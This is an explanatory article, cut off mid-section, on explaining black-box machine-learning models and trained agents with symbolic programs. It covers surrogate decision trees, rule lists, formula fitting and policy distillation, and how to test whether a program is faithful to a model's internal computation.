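# Explaining black-box models with symbolic programs

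## What it means to explain a learned model with a program

A symbolic program is text built from named quantities and explicit operations, such as "if this person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest". Since the late 1980s, researchers have written such programs, or built algorithms that write them, to explain machine-learning models whose workings people cannot read. The program may imitate a whole model, one part of it, or only its behaviour on a narrow range of cases.

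### Models as functions

Seen from outside, a learned model is a function from inputs to outputs. The simplest kind is a classifier. A training algorithm takes many examples, each an input paired with the right answer, and produces a model that gives answers for new inputs. *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin, 2016) denotes a model with yes-or-no answers as f: X → {0,1}, where X is the set of possible inputs and 0 and 1 are the two answers. The input might be a person's age, sex and criminal record, and the output a prediction of whether the police will arrest that person again within two years.

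A trained agent is a function too, but it runs in a loop. It observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and observes again. Training pushes it towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. The function that picks the action is the agent's policy. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) treat a policy as a rule for choosing an action from the current state. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) let it depend on the whole history of observations and actions. Their main test case is a simulated racing car, where the policy sets steering and acceleration based on readings from 29 sensors.

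The function is usually a neural network, stored in a file of numbers that holds everything needed to compute it. Training adjusts up to billions of connection strengths, called weights, until the network does its task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a dense web that no human can easily decipher. Nobody chose the steps the network follows, so nobody wrote them down. A person could redo every multiplication by hand and get the same output without understanding any better why the network produced it.

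Researchers disagree about how unreadable neural networks are. The older view is that a single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, tends to mix unrelated jobs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers can now understand most neurons one at a time, even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even if each neuron's contribution makes sense, a very long list of them is still hard to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a language model must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the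 smallest.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for anyone to understand and for functions whose owners keep them secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge the risk of reoffending, is one of the secret ones. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it.

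### A tree, the same tree as code, and a rule list

A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. This one forecasts re-arrest within two years:

```
More than 3 prior offences?
|-- yes: predict arrest
|-- no:  Aged 18 to 20?
         |-- yes: Male?
         |        |-- yes: predict arrest
         |        |-- no:  predict no arrest
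         |-- no:  Aged 21 to 23?
                  |-- yes: 2 or 3 prior offences?
                  |        |-- yes: predict arrest
                  |        |-- no:  predict no arrest
                  |-- no:  predict no arrest
```

Written as if-then code, the same tree looks like this:

```
if priors > 3:
    predict arrest
else if age in 18..20:
    if male: predict arrest
    else:    predict no arrest
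else if age in 21..23:
    if priors in 2..3: predict arrest
    else:              predict no arrest
else:
    predict no arrest
```

Nothing has changed except the layout. A rule list is flatter. It is a column of conditions, and the first condition that holds decides the case:

```
if age in 18..20 and male:                predict arrest
else if age in 21..23 and priors in 2..3: predict arrest
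else if priors > 3:                       predict arrest
else:                                     predict no arrest
```

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) learned the rule list from records in Broward County, Florida, with an algorithm called CORELS. They point out that every rule list is a decision tree, and every decision tree has an equivalent rule list. The tree above is their list rearranged, and the two give the same answer for every possible person.

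### The model itself, or a stand-in for another model

Angelino and colleagues meant their list to do the forecasting. They found it about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data, and a court that used it would not be relying on any other model. A list or tree used this way is an interpretable model, meaning that it does the task itself and has a form people are supposed to be able to read directly. A surrogate program is produced afterwards, as a readable account of another model that does the task.

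Surrogate trees go back to Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). Most earlier methods for extracting rules from networks either required a special kind of network or training, or assumed that each hidden unit behaved much like an on-off switch. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, Trepan, needs only the network's outputs. It first uses the network to label the training examples, then grows a tree to reproduce those labels.

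An ordinary tree-learning algorithm runs short of data as the tree gets deeper, because fewer examples reach each branch. Trepan avoids this by generating inputs that satisfy all the conditions along a branch and having the network label those too, so that every question in the tree is based on at least 1,000 examples. It expands the tree first where the tree's answers still differ most from the network's. It ends a branch once the network almost certainly gives a single answer there, and Craven and Shavlik limited the whole tree to 15 questions.

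They measured fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network gave the same answer. It ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across four data sets. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is agreement with the true labels. On their data about promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the tree agreed with the true labels slightly more often (87.6%) than with the network (85.7%).

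Trepan's trees are global surrogates, meant to hold for any input, while a local surrogate is meant to hold only near one input. To explain a single prediction, Singh and colleagues make many small random changes to the input, collect the black box's outputs, and search for a short program that reproduces them, giving most weight to the changed inputs closest to the original. They tested this on a decision tree for hospital readmissions, where they could compare the program with the tree's actual steps. The program was nearly right, except that it assumed the patient was alive. That assumption may not matter for patients like this one, but it makes the program wrong as a description of the whole tree.

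Whether a program is a surrogate depends on how people use it. Verma and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a simulated car, then searched for a short program that imitated it. The program they found for acceleration reads only two of the 29 sensors. It chooses between two target engine speeds based on the car's position across the track, and uses a standard control formula to bring the engine towards the target. They also had programs found this way drive the car. A program that drives can be judged on its laps, so its resemblance to the network hardly matters. If the same program were offered as an explanation of the network, it would leave unexplained what the network did with the other 27 sensors. Rudin objects to any use of surrogates where the stakes are high, and would have people use readable models from the start.

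### Same answers, different steps

For a nineteen-year-old man with five prior offences, the rule list predicts arrest because he is young and male. It stops at its first line, without checking his record. The tree predicts arrest because of his record and never checks his age or sex. The two programs make the same prediction for everyone, so the tree has 100% fidelity as a surrogate for the rule list, but it gives a false account of how the rule list reached its prediction for this man.

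The tree is not faithful, because its steps do not correspond to the steps of the model it stands for. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful interpretation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. Rudin gives an example where the difference would matter in court. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict the model's output fairly well with a rule about race. A defendant who read that rule would misunderstand why the model had marked him as a risk.

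High fidelity does not prove faithfulness, because two models can give the same predictions by reasoning in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work on evaluating explanations assumes they cannot. The assumption fails for real networks as well as for toy trees. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small network whose units feed back into one another, and a simple one-way chain that responds to every input with exactly the same probabilities. Experiments that only set the input and read the output can never tell the two apart, but recording from one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

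The same team compared training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. They looked at attention heads, the components that determine how much each position in a text draws on each other position. In one run, a single head was enough to carry the answer to a test task. In another, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. Accuracy was 99% in the first run and 97% in the second. A surrogate that described a one-head mechanism might score well on fidelity to both models but would misdescribe the second.

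Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and over which region of inputs, than treat it as either perfectly faithful or worthless. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs. Their approach seems right, though it makes the claim "this program explains the model" incomplete unless it specifies the region.

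### What "readable" might mean

We have not yet defined "readable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) found that the literature used such words to mean several different things, and distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton notes that working out one answer can take a very different amount of effort from understanding the entire model. In a balanced decision tree with 15 questions, for example, a person has to answer only four to reach an output. Kohler and colleagues measured the first kind of effort by the time a policy takes to choose one action, and the second by the policy's size in bytes. They first rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step Python, because fast library routines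 would otherwise hide the work that a human reader has to do.

Decomposability concerns the parts: does each input, parameter and calculation have a meaning of its own? A question in a tree usually does ("blood pressure over 150"). Numbers in a formula often don't, even when the formula is short. One of the programs that Kohler and colleagues print plays Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak-engined car must get out of a valley. It computes three scores, one for each action, and takes the action with the highest. The score for pushing left is

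0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575

and the other two look much the same. Anyone can run this by hand. With the car near the valley floor, at position −0.5, and rolling right at a speed of 0.03, the scores are about −0.83 for pushing left, 0.15 for coasting and 0.68 for pushing right, so the program pushes right. Reverse the velocity and it pushes left. It is rocking the car back and forth to build up speed, which is a sensible plan, but no single coefficient means "rock the car". Lipton adds that even a coefficient with an obvious reading can be fragile: the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

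Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, and CORELS does well by this standard. It minimises the error rate on the training data plus a fixed penalty for each rule, and when it finishes, it proves that no other rule list built from the same candidate conditions does better by that measure. With a penalty of 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Deep learning offers no comparable guarantee. People can therefore fully understand the procedure that produced a surrogate without fully understanding the one that produced the model it describes.

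Lipton argues that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so trees and rules are not inherently readable.

When a program is offered as an explanation of a model, people can ask whether it matches what the model computes and whether it explains the model. A line-by-line transcription of a large network's weights into Python, for example, would match the model perfectly but would not help anyone understand it. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human opinion of the explanation cannot settle the first question, because a person able to judge would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The second question does depend on people and what they wanted to know, and some researchers think that even a short, readable model needs explaining.

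## Fitting a program to a model's inputs and outputs

Anyone who can run a model can try to build a surrogate for it without seeing its weights, as Craven and Shavlik did with decision trees. Later researchers tried richer programs, mathematical formulas and controllers for agents, and they repeatedly had to decide which inputs to use and which disagreements between the surrogate and the model matter.

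### Programs instead of one fixed form

By 2016, methods for explaining a single prediction of any model described the model's behaviour near an input with a short weighted sum of features. Singh and colleagues argued that no single form suits every model and every reader. A weighted sum cannot express "exactly one of these two conditions holds", and a decision tree needs many branches to approximate a weighted sum. A program can express both forms, or combine them by putting a sum inside one branch of a tree. Many people can already read code, and a program can be kept short for a novice or made longer for someone who wants more detail. Singh and colleagues also hoped that tools for analysing software, such as those that look for security or privacy problems, could be used on learned models.

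The language actually used has only true and false, "and", "or" and "not", arithmetic, the input's features, and if-then-else. It has no loops, variables or recursion.

Their method looks for the program p that makes this total as small as possible:

L(f, p, Z, Π_x) + Ω(p)

Here f is the black box, Z is the set of randomly changed copies of the input x, and Π_x holds their weights. The loss L grows when the program p and f disagree, and Ω(p) penalizes complexity, such as the number of lines.

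Suppose a model flags patients at risk of lung disease, and the patient in question is a smoker in his early sixties. Four changed copies of his record give these results, where 1 means "at risk":

| Changed record | Weight | Model | "Smoker" | "Smoker and Age at least 50" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoker, 61 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| smoker, 55 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| smoker, 47 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| non-smoker, 60 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

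The weights add up to 3. The program "Smoker" is wrong about the 47-year-old, so its weighted error is 0.8/3, or 0.27. The longer program makes no errors. Each condition counts as one node, and so does the "and" that joins them, so the short program has one node and the long one has three. With a penalty of 0.1 per node, the totals are 0.37 for "Smoker" and 0.30 for the longer program, so the longer program is chosen. With a penalty of 0.2, the totals are 0.47 and 0.60, so "Smoker" is chosen. The model and the data are the same in both cases, so the penalty alone determines whether a reader learns that age matters.

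The weights also affect which program is chosen. If the 47-year-old counted as more distant, with a weight of 0.2, the error of "Smoker" would fall to 0.08 and it would be chosen even at the lower penalty. Someone who sees only the chosen program can't tell how close another came to replacing it.

In Singh and colleagues' prototype, the penalty is zero for programs with fewer than eight nodes and infinite for all others, so neither program in the example would be penalized and the longer one would win. The loss is the negative of a weighted F1 score, a standard measure that is higher when a program matches more of the model's positive answers and adds fewer of its own. The search uses simulated annealing. It repeatedly grows, shrinks or replaces a random part of the current program and keeps the changes that help. It also keeps some changes that hurt, but less and less often, to avoid settling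 too early on a mediocre program.

Singh and colleagues tried the prototype on the "adult" data, census records used to predict income, and on hospital readmissions. The black boxes were a decision tree, a random forest (which takes a vote among many trees) and a logistic regression. For one person in the census data, the tree's path included a question about education that made no real difference to the prediction, and the search found a more compact program. That program gives a good account of what mattered for this person, but it doesn't record what the tree did. The random forest needed more complicated programs. The researchers judged all of these programs readable themselves and left user studies to future work.

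Requiring a program to match a model on every sample can still leave several programs to choose from. In *Formal XAI via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, Bjørner, Judson and colleagues give a solver samples of a model's inputs and outputs and a grammar of allowed programs, and require a program that agrees with the model on every sample. They illustrate this with three tiny images, one that the model labels 7 and two that it labels 1. One program that fits all three compares a pixel with two others, and another compares two entirely different pixels. Neither program is guaranteed to agree with the model on a fourth image.

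On 100 real images of handwritten 1s and 7s, the solver took 19 seconds on average. Its programs compared about 13 pixels, while ordinary decision trees fitted to the same images needed 51. The shorter programs are easier to read, but their length is no evidence that they use the pixels the network relies on.

### Formulas

When a model's inputs are a few measured quantities, such as age and blood pressure, the surrogate can be an equation. Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, look for a formula g that stays close to the model f over the whole range of inputs. They rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, sample points uniformly from that range, and minimise the average of (g(x) − f(x))². This sampling weights combinations of values that few patients have as heavily as common ones.

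Fitting a formula is difficult because formulas come in separate kinds, and there is no obvious way to change an exponential gradually into a logarithm. The older method, symbolic regression, starts from a fixed list of building blocks and evolves combinations of them by trial and selection. Alaa and van der Schaar instead use Meijer G-functions, a family of functions controlled by a few numbers. Different settings of those numbers give e^(−x), log(1 + x), the cosine and the arctangent. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers to reduce the error, can therefore choose the kind of function as well as its coefficients.

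To handle several features at once, the method starts from Kolmogorov's theorem that sums and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of many variables. It uses a simpler version, which adds up one function for each feature and one for each product of two features. If the result falls outside the class of formulas that the user is willing to read, the algorithm tries nearby settings and, if none of them works, uses a polynomial instead.

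The method does well on functions with a known answer. Given e^(−3x), it returned almost exactly e^(−2.99x), while symbolic regression returned the quadratic x² − 1.9x + 0.9. On a Bessel function, a wave-like function common in physics, it explained 99.9% of the variation, compared with 11.6% for symbolic regression. But its formula was another Bessel function, of order 0.0003 and containing a complex number. The NeurIPS 2019 referees welcomed the method but questioned the limited evaluation and the description of the formulas as interpretable. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) returned to the question of interpretability. It describes training as very unlikely to reach parameters that people can interpret, and searches over trees of simple functions instead. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had already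 moved to projection pursuit, which builds up a formula from functions of one weighted sum of features at a time.

The medical test case used records of 2,000 British breast cancer patients. Alaa and van der Schaar trained XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, to predict death within five years. It reached an AUC of 0.833, against 0.762 for PREDICT, the risk equation that doctors most often use. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guidelines for cancer prognosis call for explicit equations, so a formula fitted to XGBoost might let doctors use what XGBoost had learned. However, the comparison leaves out the formula's own AUC, which a doctor using the formula would need to know.

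Alaa and van der Schaar also use the formula to rank the features by how steeply the predicted risk changes with each one. This ranking needs more caution than they give it, because XGBoost's output moves in jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, and the slopes in the ranking come from the smooth formula. Even if the model were smooth, a formula could closely match its outputs without matching its slopes. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by 10.

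### Why copying an agent is harder

Unlike a classifier's answers, an agent's actions affect the inputs it receives next. As a result, a program fitted to a recording of an expert's choices often copies the expert poorly. (The expert here is usually a trained network.) An expert driver, for example, stays near the middle of the road, so the recording contains no examples of getting back from the verge. When the program makes a small mistake, it reaches a situation that the recording doesn't cover and makes a larger mistake there.

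Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the copy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its performance over T steps can fall behind the expert's by an amount that grows as T²ε. The square arises, for example, when a single error leaves the copy unable to recover for the rest of the run. An error on the first step then spoils T steps, an error on the second spoils T − 1, and so on, for a total of roughly εT²/2 bad steps on average. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about five bad steps, compared with 0.1 for a copy that could recover at once.

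Their remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Let the expert act, record its states and actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Let the copy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Fit a new copy to everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the procedure keeps the copy that performs best. Its total shortfall relative to the expert is at most about uTε, where ε now measures errors in the states that the copies reach, and u is the most performance that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the shortfall grows at most in proportion to T.

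Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A linear controller learned to steer from the screen images and a human's steering. Extra laps by the human did not help because they were too similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, a controller trained only on the expert's own play kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so it had never shown what to do when standing right up against one.

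DAgger suits explaining a network because we can query the network as often as we like. Kohler and colleagues distilled roughly 40,000 small policies from trained networks, and found plain copying much less efficient than DAgger on classic control exercises and simulated robots. The small policies almost always matched the networks on the classic exercises, but on average fell short on the robots and on Atari games. No single form of policy was best on every task. Small neural networks did better on the classic exercises, and trees did better on Atari.

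### Weighting mistakes by what they cost

DAgger determines the states where the copy is compared with the expert, but it treats all disagreements alike. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example of how this can be misleading. A row of states has a large reward just off its left end and a very slightly smaller one at its right end. The expert walks left and then, at one particular state, turns down to collect the large reward. A copy that always goes left disagrees with the expert only at that state but gets no reward, while a copy that always goes right disagrees at nearly every step and gets almost the full reward.

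Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state s the weight

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on. V(s) is the total reward to expect when the expert chooses that first action too. The weight is therefore the reward lost by making the worst possible move. If the expert's move leads to a reward of 10 and the worst move to 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If the worst move ends the game with no reward, the weight is 10. VIPER runs the DAgger loop but resamples the data in proportion to these weights before fitting each decision tree, so the dangerous state appears in the training data a hundred times as often as the harmless one, and the tree-learner uses its branches there.

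This weighting makes the trees much smaller. For the Atari game Pong, described by seven numbers for the ball and paddle, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and unweighted DAgger needed 7,967. However, a VIPER tree may be a poor account of the network wherever the choice of action makes little difference to the score, because it has learned to match the network where mistakes lower the score most.

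Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly to prove things about them. In a simplified Pong where the player faces a wall, the ball and paddle move by linear rules and each path through the tree ends in a fixed action, so the game can be written as a large set of linear inequalities. The Z3 solver can search these for any starting position from which the player loses. The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two fixes, adding a question at the top of the tree and making the paddle slightly longer. Z3 proved that with either one, the player never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

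They note in a footnote that the original network did not lose from that starting position, although it may lose from others that nobody has found. This matters for explanation because the tree had a fault that the network lacked, so the proof about the repaired tree doesn't show whether the network is safe. Being able to verify the tree is a reason to run it in place of the network.

Bastani and colleagues' other proofs hold under narrower conditions. In cart-pole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, a tree with only three nodes got a perfect score, and they used Z3 to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to guarantee that the pole settles back to upright after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it had this property, so they distilled a new tree from a classical controller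 and verified that the new tree has it near the upright position. For Atari Pong they had no equations of motion, and checked only how far a state can shift before the tree changes its action. This took under three seconds per state. A leading verifier for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the same five states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

A tree that a solver can handle may still be far too large for a person to follow. The tree VIPER extracted for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER's deep trees for failing Lipton's test of simulatability. User studies can test how well people follow the small ones.

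### Searching a space of programs

Verma and colleagues keep the program short by having a person first write a "sketch", a grammar with blanks that sets the program's general shape. For the racing car, the sketch allows if-then choices between PID controllers, standard formulas that respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. The algorithm lists short templates that fit the sketch and tunes the numbers in each to imitate the network. As in DAgger, it keeps adding examples from situations that the current program gets into. It uses imitation to guide the search and stops when the program's reward stops improving.

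The search needs all of this help. Without the network as a guide, the program took 2:07 to complete a lap of the easier track, compared with 1:02 for the full method. A twelve-hour search found no program that could finish the harder track. Without the sketch, or without the situations the program itself encountered, no program finished a lap of either track.

The finished program was slower than the network, which lapped the easier track in 54 seconds, but it steered much more smoothly. It was also simple enough for Verma and colleagues to prove limits on how sharply its acceleration can change when the engine speed is steady. The program completed laps on four unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed.

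Most of the program's advantage in that last result came from cautious driving rather than its form. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program handled sharper bends simply because it drove more slowly, so they halved the reward for speed and trained new networks. Of the 13 that learned to finish the easier track, 76% could also finish one new track and 69% could finish another. Only 4 of 15 learned the harder track, but all four could also finish both of the unfamiliar tracks paired with it. Programs still clearly outperformed networks in a sparse maze that Rajabpour and colleagues designed to require a queue, a data structure that neural networks have trouble learning.

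The unfamiliar tracks also show that a program can drive well and still be a poor surrogate for the network. On one of them, the original network crashed after about 1,600 metres, while the program completed the lap. Someone using the program to predict the network's behaviour would have expected the network to finish too.

Later methods try to close this gap, sometimes by changing the network. PROPEL, by some of the same researchers, keeps the network close to what the programming language can express during training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists a method that uses counterexamples to steer programs away from unsafe states, and others that produce Python for people to edit. On simple tasks, programs can lose little performance. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports short programs that swing up a pendulum almost as well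 as the network they came from.

### Must a surrogate be either wrong or unnecessary?

Rudin argues that explanations fitted to a black-box model "must be wrong." If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. Because the reader cannot tell which, they should, in her view, trust neither the explanation nor the model. A surrogate that always agreed with the model could replace it, so the model would be unnecessary.

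The argument about 90% agreement is weaker than it looks, because a person with access to both programs can run them on the case at hand and see whether they disagree. One can also bound the error for a stated purpose. Someone who wants to know a model's general tendencies can tolerate more error than a defendant contesting a score. If 3,000 cases drawn at random from a court's caseload produce no disagreements, the rate of disagreement for that caseload is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Bastani and colleagues prove a different kind of bound, on how much reward the copied policy can lose compared with the network, given how well it fits the weighted data. Such bounds stop applying when the cases change, as they did for the racing car on its new tracks.

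Rudin also objects that a surrogate may rely on race when the model does not, however closely their outputs agree. She thinks this may have happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear, and may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than "explanations". Her terms seem right for any program fitted only to a model's outputs, at least until someone has tested the program's steps against what happens inside the model.

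Rudin says that if a surrogate matched a model perfectly, the model would have been interpretable all along. That is true in one sense, but nobody could have read the model itself. An equivalent program may be far shorter. Researchers cut one program translated from a transformer's weights down to three lines, for example. But somebody has to find the shorter program, and the model can help. Verma and colleagues' search produced nothing for the harder track until it had a network to imitate. Both they and Bastani and colleagues then use the readable program in place of the network, as Rudin recommends. Sometimes replacement comes too late, because a defendant sentenced last year with the help of a secret score wants to know about that score, even if the court has since replaced it.

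None of this justifies choosing a black box when a readable model would do as well. Rudin finds that complicated and simple models usually differ little in accuracy on structured data with meaningful features, provided the data is carefully preprocessed. She also points out that a surrogate leaves people with two models to debug. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. That would be very hard to prove, because failing to find a readable model does not show that none exists. For example, Kohler and colleagues found no small policy that could solve the Atari game Seaquest, which takes 180 numbers to describe, but they tried only linear rules, two kinds of tree and small networks.

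## How to test whether a program is faithful to the model

Here are two short programs, P and Q. Each reads three inputs, a, b and c, which are either 0 or 1.

```
P:  u = b or c
    output = a and u

Q:  p = a and b
    q = a and c
    output = p or q
```

P and Q give the same output for all eight possible inputs, so either would have 100% fidelity as a surrogate for the other. But they compute that output by different steps, and the difference shows only when someone changes an intermediate value.

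Both programs output 0 on the base input, (1,0,0). On a second input, the source (0,1,0), u is 1, while p and q are both 0. If we rerun P on the base input but replace its u with the source's u, P computes "1 and 1" and outputs 1. If we instead replace Q's p with the source's p, Q still outputs 0, because both values of p are 0. Replacing q, or p and q together, doesn't change Q's output either.

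This kind of replacement is called an interchange intervention. Suppose someone proposes P to explain a network that computes the same function. If P is right, the network holds a value for "b or c" somewhere, and replacing that value with the source's will change the output from 0 to 1. A researcher who can change the network's internal values can check whether that happens.

Researchers have proposed several other tests too. Here they are in rough order, from weakest to strongest:

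| Test | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same outputs on sampled inputs | Programs that are often wrong on ordinary cases |
| Same outputs on inputs unlike the samples | Programs that fit only because of some regularity in the samples |
| Same outputs after interventions | Programs that get the right answers by different steps |
| Completeness and minimality | Programs that omit working parts of the model or include idle ones |
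| Uniqueness | Programs with rivals that pass the other tests equally well |
| Proof over all inputs | Programs with exceptions that nobody has found |

The order is only rough because a proof may cover only the outputs. For example, checking all eight inputs proves that P and Q always give the same output, but it doesn't show how either one works.

### Comparing outputs

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses LIME, a popular method for fitting local surrogates, as an example of a test that compares only outputs. LIME's score for how well the surrogate and the model agree ignores the steps between input and output in both, so any two models with the same outputs get the same explanation. LIME's supporters present this as an advantage because it lets the method work on any model.

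Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, distinguish LIME and related methods from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network. LIME helps someone find out which parts of the input influenced a prediction, while mechanistic interpretability is about which algorithm the network runs. The same distinction applies to rules extracted from a network's outputs, such as Craven and Shavlik's trees. Such a tree leaves out the mechanism, which is a fault only if someone presents the tree as the mechanism.

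Observing a network's internal values is also not enough to test whether a program is faithful to it. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from these values. Sawant and Krejčí point out that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not how, or even whether, the network uses it.

Even a test that compares only outputs requires choosing which inputs to use. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to match brackets and to complete code. They kept some kinds of input out of the training data, such as the most deeply nested brackets. Then they simplified the trained models with common interpretability tools. One tool keeps only the few directions in which the internal values vary most, and another replaces groups of similar values with a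 single typical one.

The simplified models matched the originals better on inputs like the training data than on unfamiliar ones. In some cases the simplified model failed on unfamiliar inputs that the original handled. In others it did better than the original, which is just as misleading because someone relying on the simplified model would not expect the original to fail. One likely reason for the gap is that simplification discards directions that hardly vary on ordinary inputs but can matter a lot on unusual ones.

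### When the method guarantees the match

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, match a network on every member of a large set of inputs. They divide one input into about ten pieces, such as phrases in a prompt or patches of an image, and run the network on all 1,024 ways of masking some of the pieces. They then write the network's score for a particular answer as a sum of terms:

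h(x′) = Σ I_S^and · [every piece in S is visible] + Σ I_S^or · [at least one piece in S is visible]

Here x′ is the masked input, S is a group of pieces, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The numbers I are the effects of the groups. Zhang and colleagues choose these effects to minimize the sum of their absolute values while keeping h within a small tolerance of the network's score on every masked version.

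The close match is therefore a requirement of the fitting procedure, and some set of numbers will always meet it. Suppose there are only two pieces, and the network's score is 0 when both are masked, 2 when only the first is visible, 3 when only the second is visible, and 9 when both are. An effect of 2 for the first piece, 3 for the second and 4 for the pair reproduces all four scores. Any other scores would have worked as well, including random ones. Nor can the match distinguish programs like P and Q. Using only "and" terms, both come out as

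(a and b) + (a and c) − (a and b and c)

The procedure does not guarantee that a few terms will be enough, so the number needed is better evidence of faithfulness. Ten pieces give 2,048 possible terms. In tests on image classifiers, language models and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of terms with a noticeable effect ranged from 10 to 79, depending on the model. The 100 largest terms accounted for about 99.7% of the variation in the networks' scores.

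Zhang and colleagues attribute this to two conditions that well-trained networks usually meet. On average, the score rises as more pieces become visible, and it rises smoothly. From these conditions they derive a limit on the number of noticeable terms, though the limit also depends on how far positive and negative effects cancel out, which they measured rather than derived. Neither condition involves the network's architecture or weights, so the result covers many kinds of network, which they count as a strength. It is a weakness for testing faithfulness, however, because two networks that work differently but give every masked input the same score would get the same terms.

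They also give evidence that the terms transfer between inputs and between models. They took 50 photographs of people wearing glasses, divided each face into nine parts, and collected the 100 most frequent terms. These covered 83% of the noticeable terms in an average photograph. For 100 models of motorbikes, the figure was 69%. The procedure they describe has no held-out examples, so some of this overlap would occur even if the terms did not transfer. They then compared two pairs of language models from different developers and found that the members of each pair shared many terms, especially those with only one or two pieces. When they trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a data set, the copies shared over 70% of the effect of single pieces but only about a third of the effect of groups of six.

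This makes it unlikely that the terms are accidents of one input or one network, but it is weaker evidence about how the networks work. In the comparison of language models, for example, Zhang and colleagues examined the word to which both models gave the highest probability, so the models already agreed on the answer. They accept that their terms are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes, and that other descriptions are possible. They also hold that the network as a whole encodes the terms, so the terms can't be found in any particular part of it.

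### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues generalize the test on P and Q into a definition of when a program describes what happens inside a network. Let L be the network and H the program. Each is a set of variables with a rule for computing every variable from the others. The network's variables are its neurons, and the program's are quantities such as u.

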